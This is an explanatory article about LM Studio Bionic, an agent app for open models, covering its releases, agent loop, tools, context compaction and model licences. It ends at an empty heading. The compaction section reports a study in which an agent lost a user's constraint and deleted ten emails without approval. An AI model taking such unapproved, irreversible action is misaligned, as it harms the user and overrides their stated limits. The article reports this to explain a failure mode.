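# LM Studio Bionic: an AI agent built for open models

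## LM Studio and the launch of Bionic

LM Studio Bionic is a desktop application in which an AI agent writes code, does research and edits documents, spreadsheets and slides. Element Labs, a New York company, released it on 16 July 2026. The company also makes LM Studio, a program for running language models on one's own computer, and publishes under that name. Bionic uses models that anyone can download, while better-known agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code normally use their makers' own models on remote servers. Users can run Bionic's model on the same computer, on another machine they own, or in LM Studio's paid cloud service.

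### Models, weights and agents

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. With further training, it can also answer questions, write working code and request actions. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, a list of billions of numbers, or trillions in the largest models. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Running a model is called inference. The computer does arithmetic with the weights to turn input text into new tokens. The largest models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so most people use them over the internet.

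Anyone may download the weights of an open model, while the maker of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model only as a service. An open model's licence may still impose conditions. The licence of Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a clause that can require a licensee to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed this out on his blog and credited Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source". Element Labs is less precise and uses both "open" and "open-source" for the same models.

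A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model joined to software, called the harness, that carries out the actions the model specifies, returns the results to it and repeats this until the task is done. Suppose someone has a folder of forty scanned receipts and wants to know what they spent each month. A chatbot can explain how to set up the spreadsheet, while an agent lists the folder, opens the receipts, writes the spreadsheet, adds up the columns and goes back to any receipt whose total looks wrong. If the model is open and runs on the same computer, the receipts can stay on that computer.

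### The company before Bionic

Yagil Burowski, a former Apple engineer, founded Element Labs in 2023, according to NeuronFeed's short company profile, *Local AI for everyone*. LM Studio came out in May of that year. The program downloads, runs and serves language models on macOS, Windows and Linux, according to Real Python's *LM Studio*. Serving later mattered for agents because it lets other programs send requests to a local model instead of a remote service, in the same format they would use for OpenAI's models.

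At first the program was free only for home use, and companies needed a separate commercial licence. Element Labs had written this rule shortly after the launch to keep its business options open, and dropped it on 8 July 2025. LM Studio (2025) explained that people tried the program at home and wanted to use it at work, but some teams gave up because they didn't want to go through a full procurement process or breach the terms. The company continued to sell an enterprise plan with single sign-on and control over which models employees may run.

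The same post has the best first-hand figures on the company's size at the time, listing nine people and two summer interns, "millions of downloads" and dozens of enterprise deployments. LM Studio's hiring page, *Join us to make local AI accessible & useful*, now cites "millions of users around the world". This recruiting line is undated, doesn't define a user, and covers LM Studio as a whole, so it doesn't show how many people use Bionic. Built In NYC's *LM Studio*, an undated profile on a jobs site, lists 44 employees.

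The only figure for LM Studio's funding comes from a third party. VCBacked's *LM Studio*, an entry in a database of start-up investments, lists a total of 19.3 million dollars, with the latest round in May 2025 and Torch Capital among the investors. The total is best treated as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

The company had been adding features for agents to LM Studio for some time. By mid-2025 the program could pass a model's tool calls (structured requests to read a file, run a search and so on) to other software, and it supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. On 28 January 2026 the company released version 0.4.0, which came with llmster, a variant for servers that has no graphical interface (LM Studio, 2026). The new version could also process several requests to one model at the same time, four by default, whereas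 earlier versions queued them. This helps when an agent splits a task into parts or a user runs several agents at once.

Two days later, LM Studio released version 0.4.1, which added an interface that accepts requests in Anthropic's format (LM Studio, 2026). Users could now run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a local model. LM Studio's *Claude Code* describes a short setup in which the user starts LM Studio's server and points Claude Code to a port on their own computer instead of Anthropic's servers. Claude Code then works as before, except that an open model on that computer answers its requests. LM Studio users could therefore run an agent with a local model half a year before Bionic, though the harness came from a company whose business is closed models.

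In April 2026 Element Labs completed its purchase of Locally AI, an app that runs models on Apple devices, and its creator, Adrien Grondin, joined the company, as AI Engineer's *Running Gemma 4 On-Device* reports. On 4 June the app became LM Studio's own iPhone and iPad app. Its LM Link feature, an encrypted connection between a user's devices, let a phone use a model running on a bigger machine at home or at work. LM Studio's *Run (your largest) local models from your iPhone* (2026) presents this as the main reason for the app. Between that release and Bionic's, LM Studio also updated its engine for Apple computers to speed up long, repetitive agent work.

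### The announcement of 16 July 2026

Bionic replaced the harness, the one piece that users had been borrowing. In its launch post, LM Studio (2026) called Bionic the biggest leap in the program's evolution, but it is a separate app. The LM Studio app continues alongside it, mainly for people who want to adjust low-level settings. Mendes (2026), in *LM Studio launches Bionic, a new AI agent app for open models*, reported versions for Mac and Windows, as did Ben (2026) in *Lokale Alternative zu Claude und Codex*, a German report from the following day. Ben described the app as a preview, though it had reached version 1.0.2 by 19 July.

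The slogan, "the AI agent made for open models", claims that Bionic is an agent, which acts on files as well as chatting about them, and that it suits open models in particular. The launch post gives little support for the second claim. In it, LM Studio names two models that work well with Bionic, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code, and expects open models to keep improving, but describes no feature that an open model needs and a closed one would not. In *LM Studio Bionic*, the launch-day thread that minimaxir started on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter asked why it was made for open models "specifically", and others could not see how it differed from the free harnesses they already used with LM Studio. The best answer came from minimaxir, who said that for someone who wants local models, one app is less trouble than running a server and connecting an agent to it by hand.

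Element Labs also said the agent was good enough for "real work". In a Code project, programmers could point Bionic at a folder, ask it to investigate, edit or debug, and see every change marked line by line. A Work project was for documents, PDFs, slide decks and spreadsheets, with web search for outside information. Bitdoze's *LM Studio Bionic Review* (2026), a hands-on test from the first weeks, called Bionic an early product whose coding depended almost entirely on the model loaded into it.

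Users can choose to run Bionic locally or in the cloud. The launch post has the heading "Natively Local", and users can download models inside the app and run them with the same software that LM Studio uses. Dictation also runs on the device, using Voxtral, a speech model from the French company Mistral AI, and can type the resulting text into any other app. For models too large for the user's own hardware, the post advertises LM Studio's Secure Cloud service.

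The company's privacy promise covers all users of Bionic and both ways of using it. Under its Zero Data Retention policy, the company keeps neither a request nor its answer once the request is complete. It also promised never to train models on users' data. A commenter in the Hacker News thread doubted that this could hold for cloud models. Burowski replied that it did, because the company had negotiated the same terms with its inference and web search providers. Since these providers handle part of the data, the promise depends on their compliance.

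The post is more specific about file safety. In a Work project, Bionic processes documents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to protect the rest of the computer, and saves checkpoints, earlier versions of the files that the user can restore. The post describes neither safeguard for Code projects, where an agent can do more damage. Element Labs also promised "better cost control", though not necessarily low cost. Local models are free to use and cloud models charge by usage, so users can limit their spending by picking the right model for each task.

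The sharpest objection on launch day was that LM Studio and Bionic are both closed source, as one commenter pointed out. Outsiders therefore cannot read the code of an app whose selling points are openness and privacy. Critics argued that people choose local models mostly for privacy, and that an app with investors behind it could change its behaviour in any update. Minimaxir was unimpressed and asked whether that was a scandal. Another user would have preferred open source but was willing to pay for a well-made closed program as long as open alternatives existed. The objection has some force, because a published promise about data is harder to check when the code is secret, but it is not evidence that Element Labs has broken such a promise.

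### Releases from July to December 2026

Bionic has changed so quickly that descriptions of it soon go out of date. On 27 July, eleven days after the launch, LM Studio (2026) added Kimi K3 to the cloud service. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and can take in a million tokens at once, enough for a large codebase or many long documents. Cheaper models followed, and in late August 9to5Mac reported the arrival of GLM-5.3-Flash, priced much lower than GLM-5.2.

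Version 1.1.0, released on 27 August, replaced the separate Code and Work projects with a single project type. Users now turn coding abilities on or off for each session, or conversation with the agent. LM Studio's *Bionic 1.1.0* (2026) also lists chats outside any project and an automatic review of commands before the agent runs them. Reviews and instructions from the first six weeks, including LM Studio's documentation of the two project types, therefore describe the program as it was before these changes.

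Bionic became available for Linux on 8 September, and LM Studio's *Bionic 1.1.2* (2026) lists "Bionic for Linux" among that day's changes. Voice transcription for Linux followed a week later, according to LM Studio's *Changelog*. Bitdoze's early review describes Bionic as running on macOS, Windows and Linux from the start, but most of the evidence is against this. Both launch reports mention only Mac and Windows, and 9to5Mac still called Bionic a Mac and Windows platform in late August. The reviewer, who tested on a Mac, may have been thinking of LM Studio itself, which did run on Linux.

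In the second half of September, the agent became able to read earlier parts of its own history, and Mac users got a faster engine for one family of models. The launch post had invited people to keep using LM Studio alongside Bionic, but LM Studio's *Changelog* (2026) does not record that the two can run together until the entry for version 1.1.8, dated 12 October. While LM Studio is open, Bionic uses it for local inference, which requires LM Studio 0.4.26 or newer. The entry suggests that the two apps interfered with each other before October.

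Version 1.2.1, released on 16 November, let Bionic start and steer agents on the user's other computers over LM Link, including servers that run only llmster. It also added experimental support for models from outside services, which a commenter had requested on launch day. Version 1.2.4 followed on 3 December with connectors for Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. Bionic could already reach other services, such as Notion, when Bitdoze tested it in the summer.

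## How the agent carries out a task

### The harness and its neighbours

The harness is the part of Bionic that turns a model's text into work on files. LM Studio describes Bionic as "an excellent agentic harness". *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the equation Agent = Model + Harness and counts all code, configuration and logic other than the model as harness. Taken literally, this would include the engine that runs the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a narrower definition that suits Bionic better, in which the harness is the system around the model that controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back to it, where the state of the work is kept and when the work may stop.

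The model only turns a context (text, and sometimes images) into an output. It keeps no data between calls, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation at every step. A simple chat program does this too, but it makes one call per question, returns one answer, and changes nothing outside the conversation. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* treats this as the limiting case of an agent, with one call and no actions. In practice, chat programs and agents have become harder to tell apart, because LM Studio's own chat window has been able to use outside tools since June 2025.

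An inference server only runs the model for other programs, and LM Studio's *Integrations* describes LM Studio in this role. If the output contains a tool call, the program that sent the request usually carries it out. In Leanpub's *Local Agents With LM Studio Bionic*, a chapter from a book about LM Studio, LM Studio manages models and serves requests, while Bionic runs the tool loop. The chapter also has readers keep their models in LM Studio and let Bionic use them. That works, but Bionic can download and run models without LM Studio, so it contains an inference engine as well as a harness.

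### A coding task, step by step

The *Coding* page of LM Studio's Bionic documentation suggests a task that shows most of the loop. The user first creates a project, switches on "Allow coding" and chooses the folder that holds the code. Bionic then indexes the folder so that it can search the files. Next, the user asks Bionic to find the code that validates uploaded images, explain how it works, add support for a new size limit, update the tests and run only the relevant ones.

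Element Labs keeps Bionic's code closed, so outsiders can't read its exact loop, but other harnesses give a good idea of it. The harness documented in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) first sets up its instructions and tools. It then assembles the conversation, calls the model, and checks whether the reply is a final answer or a tool call. If it's a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, checks that the conversation still fits in the model's context window, and starts again. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the same basic loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex is easier to check because OpenAI publishes the code of its command-line version (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026).

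For the image task, the first call to the model contains the harness's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any standing instructions for the project, and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps a search for "upload" and "image". The harness runs the search and adds the matching lines to the conversation. On the next call, the model uses those lines to request one of the files. If this file only checks that the upload is a picture, the model can search for the function that calls this check and find where a size check belongs.

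LM Studio advertises "agentic code search" but doesn't define the term. It usually means that the model uses the results of each search to choose the next one, as a programmer would when following a function from file to file. A simpler system searches once and gives the model the best matches. The agentic method takes more steps, but the model can search again if the first results are poor.

The documentation recommends that users let Bionic inspect and explain the code, then confirm the change and its constraints before any editing starts. This is good advice for the documentation's example prompt, which mentions "the new size limit" without giving a number. The agent might find the number in a specification inside the folder, ask for it, or guess. The prompt asks for everything at once, so a user who wants to catch a wrong guess early should tell the agent to stop after the explanation.

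To edit a file, the model outputs another tool call with the file's path and the new text, and the harness writes the change to disk. The model then outputs a call to run the tests. If the new limit is 10 megabytes and an old test uploads a 12-megabyte picture, the test fails. The harness returns the error message, and the model can correct the test and run it again. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar sequence for a bug fix, in which the agent reads several files, runs the tests, edits, tests again, fixes a style error and tests once more.

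The test run matters because its result doesn't depend on the model's account of its own work. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends this approach in general, using ordinary code to compare the agent's claims with the real state of things. However, the run checks only what the tests cover. Running just the relevant suite saves time and keeps the conversation short, but it won't reveal whether the new limit has broken something elsewhere in the program.

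The loop normally ends when the model replies with plain text and no tool call. Since version 1.2.3, released on 25 November, Bionic has had a default limit of two minutes for each command, and it saves long output for the agent to consult later, according to LM Studio. With the limit, a test suite that hangs no longer has to hold up the whole task. When the agent has finished, the user reviews the changed lines in Bionic and, if the folder is under version control, in Git.

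All of this depends on the harness recognising the model's tool calls. In Bitdoze's July test with a very small model, some attempts to write files failed, and the agent sometimes printed the whole file in the chat instead. This can look like success even though the file on disk hasn't changed. Bugs in the harness can also cause failures. Version 1.2.3 fixed one that made tool calls from a model named Inkling appear as raw text.

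### A document task

LM Studio's *Working with Documents* gives a similar example for office work. The user attaches three proposals and asks for a short decision memo with a recommendation, the risks and a comparison table, saved as decision-memo.md. The loop is the same. The agent reads the proposals with document tools, the model drafts the memo, the harness saves it in the project, and the user asks for revisions in the same session. LM Studio recommends naming a specific result and file format. For slides or reports, it also recommends stating the audience, length and tone.

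The memo has no equivalent of the test suite, so a wrong price for the second proposal would not trigger an error. Someone has to compare the memo with the proposals, and the agent's claim to have done so is weaker evidence than a passed test. If the user turns on web search in the settings, the agent can also look up outside facts, such as a supplier's current prices. In the version Bitdoze tried, web search required LM Studio's cloud plan.

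At launch, the memo belonged in a Work project and the image task in a Code project. According to LM Studio, Code projects came with file, search, Git and shell tools. The shell is the most powerful of the four because it runs typed commands. According to the Leanpub chapter, the split makes sense because the two kinds of work need different tools and guardrails. But many tasks need both sets. For instance, the new size limit might be in a Word document that the agent would have to read before editing the code.

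Element Labs soon came to share this view. Six days after the launch, it gave the coding agent document tools, according to LM Studio's *Bionic 1.0.3* (2026). This was a step towards merging the two types, which it did in August. Some instructions are now out of date. In its undated Bionic guide, Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and other online services, still tells users to create a Code project.

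### Projects, sessions and sub-sessions

A project keeps related files and sessions together. LM Studio's *Projects and Sessions* defines a session as a conversation and task thread, and recommends separate sessions for work that needs its own instructions or history. Sessions in the same project can use the same files. One could add the size limit while another updates the documentation, and both would keep running when the user switched tabs. The user can also fork a session at one of the agent's replies, for example to try a second design without losing the first.

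For large tasks, the documentation suggests asking Bionic to divide the investigation into parts, which it can give to sub-sessions that run in parallel. In the image example, one sub-session could trace uploads from the website while another traced uploads from a phone app. Each might read twenty files and return two paragraphs. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on managing long agent tasks, notes that agents that divide work this way get shorter results back, so the main conversation grows more slowly. However, the main session doesn't see the code behind those paragraphs, so it can easily miss a detail they leave out.

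LM Studio's *Bionic 1.0.2* (2026) already lists a setting for "exploration agents", which sounds like an early form of the same feature. On a local model, sub-sessions benefit from the parallel requests that LM Studio added in January, but they share one computer, so four sub-sessions won't finish the work four times as fast as one.

Since version 1.1.0, the user can choose a second model to process images when the main model handles only text, according to LM Studio. An agent with a text-only model can then work from a screenshot of the failing upload form, although it gets the second model's description instead of the image.

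### Outside tools

Bionic's own tools cover files, commands and the web. For services such as GitHub, Notion or Stripe, it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic originally developed, according to InfoQ's *LM Studio 0.3.17 Adds Model Context Protocol (MCP) Support* (2025). Each service needs an MCP server, a program that runs on the user's computer or elsewhere and offers a set of tools, each with a name, a description and its expected inputs. Bionic gives these details to the model, forwards the model's calls to the server, and adds the results to the conversation as it does for its own tools.

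Setting up a server often takes little more than a login. According to LM Studio's *MCP Integrations*, the user approves access in a browser, then the program stores the access token and the service's tools become available. In the image task, an agent connected to GitHub could look up the discussion in which the team agreed on the limit. LM Studio's *Use MCP Servers* warns people never to install servers from sources they don't trust, since some can run arbitrary code and access local files.

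Tool descriptions also take up room. A model can only call a tool that it has some information about, and the simplest way to provide this is to include every tool's description in every request to the model. If a user has connected services with 40 tools in all, and each description takes 250 tokens, the descriptions fill 10,000 tokens, almost a third of a 32,000-token context window, even when the task needs none of the tools. On 21 October, Bionic 1.1.9 introduced "on-demand MCP tool discovery" to reduce this use of context. LM Studio doesn't explain the method or say how much it saves, but in such schemes the model generally starts with a way to search for tools and receives a full description only when it finds one it needs.

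Cloudflare's MCP server is an extreme example because its programming interface has more than 2,500 endpoints, or separate operations. Even at 100 tokens each, their descriptions would take up 250,000 tokens, more than many models can take in. Cloudflare says it covers them all in about 1,000 tokens by offering just two tools, one to search the operations and one to execute code. The model looks up the operations it needs and writes a short JavaScript program to call them. This adds a step and demands more of the model, which has to decide to search for a tool it hasn't seen.

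### Skills

A skill is a file named SKILL.md with instructions for a particular kind of task, plus supporting files if necessary. Agents that use this format typically start with only each skill's name and a short description, and read the rest when a task seems to need it. A team that often writes decision memos could have a skill that specifies the headings, the columns of the comparison table and how to rate risks. Unlike an MCP server, which adds actions the agent can take, a skill mainly provides instructions for using the actions it already has.

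Element Labs announced the skills feature on 17 August, although the release notes of 19 July already mention a display for skills in use. According to LM Studio's *Skills*, users can install a skill from a web address, ask Bionic to write one based on a task it has just completed, or use those they already have in Codex and Claude Code. They can type @ in the chat to choose a skill from a list.

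The same page says that Bionic uses relevant skills automatically, but LM Studio's *Bionic now supports skills* (2026) says only that this might work, "depending on the model you use". The second claim is easier to believe, because a weak model may well fail to connect a skill's short description with the task. Choosing the skill by hand avoids that problem, though the model still has to follow the skill's instructions.

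### Voice input

When a user speaks a request, the local speech model, Voxtral, transcribes it and the agent receives the transcript, according to LM Studio's *Voice Input in Bionic*. The agent then proceeds as if the user had typed the text, so it's worth checking the transcript for errors, such as "fifty megabytes" instead of "fifteen".

Mistral AI (2026) released Voxtral Realtime, a version for live speech, in February under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and said its delay could be set to less than 200 milliseconds. LM Studio doesn't specify which Voxtral it uses, but it describes a multilingual real-time model, which fits this one. Bitdoze found transcription fast once the model had loaded, and put the model's size at about 3 gigabytes. The main model can't use that memory while Voxtral is loaded. Users can keep Voxtral loaded for a quicker start, but since 29 October this option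 has been off by default on Macs with less than 32 gigabytes of memory. Bionic can now also read its answers aloud without sending them to a server.

### When the context window fills up

Every step of the loop makes the conversation longer. If instructions and tool descriptions use 6,000 tokens of the 32,000-token window from earlier, and each file the agent reads adds 3,000, only 2,000 tokens are left after eight files, before the agent has edited anything. A larger window only postpones the problem, and models also tend to use a long context less well than a short one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes this "context rot" as a reason for agents to shorten the conversation before they have to.

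*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes managing context as the whole purpose of a harness. At every step, the harness should give the model everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. Sub-sessions, skills and on-demand tools help by keeping text out of the conversation, and compaction condenses the text already in it.

*Slipstream* describes the usual procedure. The agent pauses while a model writes a summary, then resumes with the summary in place of the conversation. Bionic's summary prompt isn't public, but *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, prints the one used in its experiments. With that prompt, the model writes a handoff note to another agent, covering progress and key decisions, constraints, remaining steps and any critical data. The harness keeps the original request and the most recent action with its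 result, and removes the rest. For the image task, a good note would name the function that checks uploads, give the chosen limit, and list the tests that still fail. It could leave out the full text of the files, since the agent can read them again.

The UK AI Security Institute documents two simpler alternatives for its own agent software: removing items such as old tool results, or trimming the history to a set percentage. It considers them good for short and medium tasks, where the aim is to keep as much of the original history as possible.

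*Context Compaction Theory* points out that with any of these methods, the model no longer receives whatever the harness removes. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that the agent can't detect an error in a summary from the summary alone. That paper promotes a rival technique, so it may be biased against compaction, but this point is hard to dispute. According to the documentation of Kiro, another coding agent, its summaries always preserve file paths and key decisions but may condense the details of tool calls and past errors, and the full history can't be recovered within the session.

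On 17 September, LM Studio introduced "Introspection" in Bionic 1.1.4. This feature lets the agent read earlier messages in its own history and lets users point the agent to other sessions with @. If a limit appears in a summary only as "as agreed", the agent can find the number in the original message.

How much this helps is uncertain. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested a similar approach, in which the harness saved the full conversation to a file before each compaction. Neither this nor any other strategy it tested consistently beat an ordinary summary. But the paper notes that in real sessions, much of the context consists of user instructions that exist nowhere else. If a summary leaves those instructions out, the agent can't recover them by rereading source files. Introspection may therefore be more useful to people who steer the agent as it works than these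 results suggest.

The same paper reports that of three rules to remember, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studied "side constraints", which govern how an agent should do a task and keep applying as the task continues. In one of its examples, the summary dropped such a constraint and described the job only as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. In the best result, 28.6% of the constraints that users had given coding agents in real work survived.

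Bionic had a similar problem with AGENTS.md, a file in many coding projects that contains standing instructions for any agent working there, such as which test command to use or which folders to leave alone. Until version 1.2.1, released on 16 November, Bionic could lose these instructions after compaction. The one-line changelog entry for the fix doesn't give the cause or how long the bug had existed. Most likely, Bionic put the instructions into the conversation at the start, and the summary later replaced them along with everything else.

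This sort of failure is hard to notice. In the image task, after an hour of following a rule against touching the payment code, the agent might break it with no error message. AGENTS.md would still have been in the folder, and from mid-September the agent could also look through its earlier messages, but neither helped much if the summary didn't indicate that there were rules to look up.

Element Labs also made compaction more reliable that autumn for sessions with many images and for conversations that had exceeded the model's limit. On 20 November, it fixed a bug that made the agent stop unexpectedly after a summary.

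The harness can easily preserve a file like AGENTS.md by inserting its text again after every compaction. Rules that a user types into the chat are harder to preserve. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a separate program that extracts these rules and stores them outside the summary, but Bionic's release notes don't mention such a program. A rule that must apply throughout a project is therefore safer in AGENTS.md than in a chat message.

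## What "made for open models" means

"Open" in Bionic's slogan can mean several things. People call a model open when anyone may download its weights, when its licence lets anyone use it for any purpose, or when its maker has also published the training code and a full account of the training data. A model can be open in one of these ways but not the others. LM Studio's *Pricing* groups Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as "open source models", although their licences differ and none of them is open in every sense.

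### Weights, licences and training data

An open model must at least have downloadable weights, because Bionic can't run it locally without them. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that open-weight models from Chinese companies held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can try hundreds of models.

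Having a model's weights makes it possible to run it, but the licence determines what people may do with it. The short MIT licence, written for ordinary software, allows almost anything as long as copies keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is longer but nearly as permissive. Licences like these let other people build on a model. For instance, the developer DeepReinforce made the coding model Ornith-1.0 from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Willison, who ran Ornith in LM Studio, concluded that this was allowed because both older models have Apache 2.0 licences. Earlier Gemma models came with extra terms of use.

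The strictest meaning of "open" comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the maker to release all the necessary code, data and weights under approved legal terms, except for data that it can't legally share. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, change and share it. Even if the maker withholds some data, it must describe all the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including where the data came from and how the maker selected, labelled and filtered it.

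Few well-known models come close to being fully open. K2-V2, from a project at a university in Abu Dhabi, aims to be, and *Latest open artifacts (#17)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes it as part of a "fully open-source model series". It is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is more typical. It has an Apache 2.0 licence, but Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the company's documentation of the model's training data.

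### Five models and their licences

Bionic's cloud service offers the first three models in this table. The other two are small enough to run on a well-equipped personal computer. Users can look for models like these on Bionic's Explore page, which can filter by file format and shows what will fit the device.

| Model | Maker | Country | Licence | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 License | Agreement with Moonshot for larger hosting businesses; display of the model's name in very large products |
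| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | Its own, close to MIT | Security review for the very largest hosting businesses |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | China | MIT | None |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | China | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | United States | Apache 2.0 | None |

Kimi K3 has the most restrictive licence of the five. The licence, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, lets people use, change, share and sell the model, but a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it runs a "Model as a Service" business and its revenue exceeds 20 million dollars in any 12 months. Such a business gives customers access to a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. The threshold counts the company's and its affiliates' revenue from any source. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the figure "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells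 models already exceeds it. The licence also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. The K2 licence, from July 2025, had only a display requirement of this kind (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

Neither condition affects most Bionic users. A programmer who has K3 fix a bug isn't selling access to the model, and the licence exempts internal use. Element Labs is a less clear case because it offers K3 to paying customers. However, Moonshot's definition excludes products that embed the model in a harness and services that only relay requests to models hosted by others, so Element Labs may not need an agreement.

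GLM-5.3 is a milder case. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, used the MIT licence up to GLM-5.2, one of the two models that LM Studio recommended at Bionic's launch. For GLM-5.3, released in August, it added a clause requiring hosting businesses with more than 10 billion dollars in revenue, 500 times Moonshot's threshold, to pass a security review whose scope Z.ai decides. noze's *GLM-5.3* concludes that the licence falls outside the Open Source Initiative's definition because some users need permission, but that it works like MIT for everyone except the giant cloud companies. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, are more worried because the licence doesn't define "affiliates", so a small company with a very large investor might not know whether the clause applies to it. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence.

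DeepSeek V4 Flash also has an MIT licence, which covers both the V4 repository and the weights. NVIDIA's page for a compressed version of the model, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-NVFP4*, confirms that commercial use is allowed.

Qwen's licence depends on the size of the model. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that developers may modify and redistribute the 27-billion-parameter version commercially, while the largest Qwen3.8 has a custom licence. A user who reads only the family name could easily pick a model with the wrong licence.

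Meta returned to open models with Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) describes it as purpose-built for agents on consumer hardware, which makes it an obvious candidate for Bionic. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed its "clean" licence after the "janky" ones Meta used for its older Llama models.

Brand and Lambert see these changes as part of a wider pattern. In 2025 many Chinese companies adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 after DeepSeek switched its R1 model to MIT. In 2026 Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0, while the Chinese companies with the strongest open models made their licenses more restrictive. The likely reason is that a company that sells access to its own model loses business when a larger cloud company hosts the same weights. The restrictions therefore mainly affect hosts, and models that few people could run at home anyway.

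Forkast argues that custom licences also reduce downloads, but its figures don't support this well. Kimi K3 has 2.78 million downloads, about six times as many as GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an MIT licence. The models came out at different times and differ greatly in size, so their download counts are weak evidence about the effect of licences.

None of the five models meets the training-data requirement in the Open Source Initiative's definition, because none of their makers is known to have published a description from which an outsider could build an equivalent model. The licences for K3 and GLM-5.3 include training code in their definition of the software, but this only sets the terms for whatever code the makers release. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark, so anyone repeating the process would also need Muse Spark. By the Open Source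 Initiative's definition, LM Studio should call its models "open" rather than "open source".

### Tool calls and reasoning in different formats

"Made for open models" can also be an engineering claim. When a harness uses a closed model, the model maker's servers normally convert the output into a standard structure before sending it. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, software on that computer, such as Bionic, has to do the conversion.

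In an example from its developer documentation, LM Studio gives a model a tool for looking up delivery dates and asks about order 123. The model writes the tool's name and the order number between opening and closing tags, in JSON, a common notation for structured data. LM Studio finds the tags, reads the JSON and converts the request to the format that OpenAI's programming interface uses. If it can't read the request, it returns the model's whole output as ordinary text. According to the documentation, this can happen with smaller models and with models that haven't been trained to use tools.

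Such a failure can end an agent's task without an error message, because the harness may treat a garbled request to open a file as the final answer.

Even a well-formed call can go unrecognized, because model families use different formats. Hamr's *Tool-Call Parsing* lists tagged blocks, Python-style function calls, special tokens, and markup specific to one model family. To read the file upload.py, one model might write `{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "upload.py"}}` between two tags, while another might write `read_file(path="upload.py")`. A parser that looks only for the tags will miss the second call. Server software has the same problem. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* instructs operators to select a parser when they start the server, and offers a fallback for models that aren't on its list.

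Reasoning needs similar treatment. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they mark where it begins and ends in different ways. If the harness doesn't recognise the marks, the reasoning ends up in the answer. Reasoning settings also vary. GLM-5.3 has three levels of reasoning effort and defaults to the highest, while Qwen3.8-27B lets users switch reasoning off for a single request. GLM-5.3 also has a clear_thinking setting, which is off by default in the model's template but, according to noze, should be on in conversation.

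Three fixes in Bionic's release notes show where this can go wrong. On 22 July, six days after the launch, LM Studio fixed how Bionic detects "native" tool use in Gemma 4. An older version of LM Studio's *Tool Use* distinguishes native support, in which the program works with the model's own format, from a default method for all other models. Bionic had probably failed to recognise that Gemma 4 had its own format. If so, the model could still have used tools, but in a format it hadn't learned in training, which tends to cause more errors.

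The 5 November fix for Flint models concerned the model's input. Open models usually come with a chat template, a short script that arranges the instructions, messages, tool descriptions and results in the layout the model learned in training. Bionic had trouble parsing Flint's template. A capable model can perform badly if its input arrives in the wrong layout, and users may then blame the model.

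The bug that made Inkling's tool calls appear as raw text also affected its reasoning output, according to LM Studio. The release that fixed it also added Inkling support to Splash, one of Bionic's engines for Macs. The bug may therefore have come from fitting a new model to that engine, though LM Studio doesn't link the two in the release notes.

Other developers do this work as well. In November, more than two months after the weights for *GLM-5.3* became public, a contributor to its Hugging Face page proposed a change to make the model's chat template work in llama.cpp, an open-source engine that Bionic also uses. The problem may not have affected people who used GLM-5.3 through Bionic's cloud, where a server does the parsing.

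Supporting open models therefore takes real, continuing work, but Bionic isn't the only program that benefits, since LM Studio's server also parses tool calls for any other harness connected to it. Open models can also run in harnesses that aren't marketed for them. Z.ai, for example, ran its own published tests of GLM-5.3 in Claude Code. A commenter in minimaxir's launch-day thread wondered whether Element Labs had "optimized it really hard for small models". Such optimization would be a stronger reason for the slogan, but the company hasn't published a comparison that would confirm it.

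### A closed-source app

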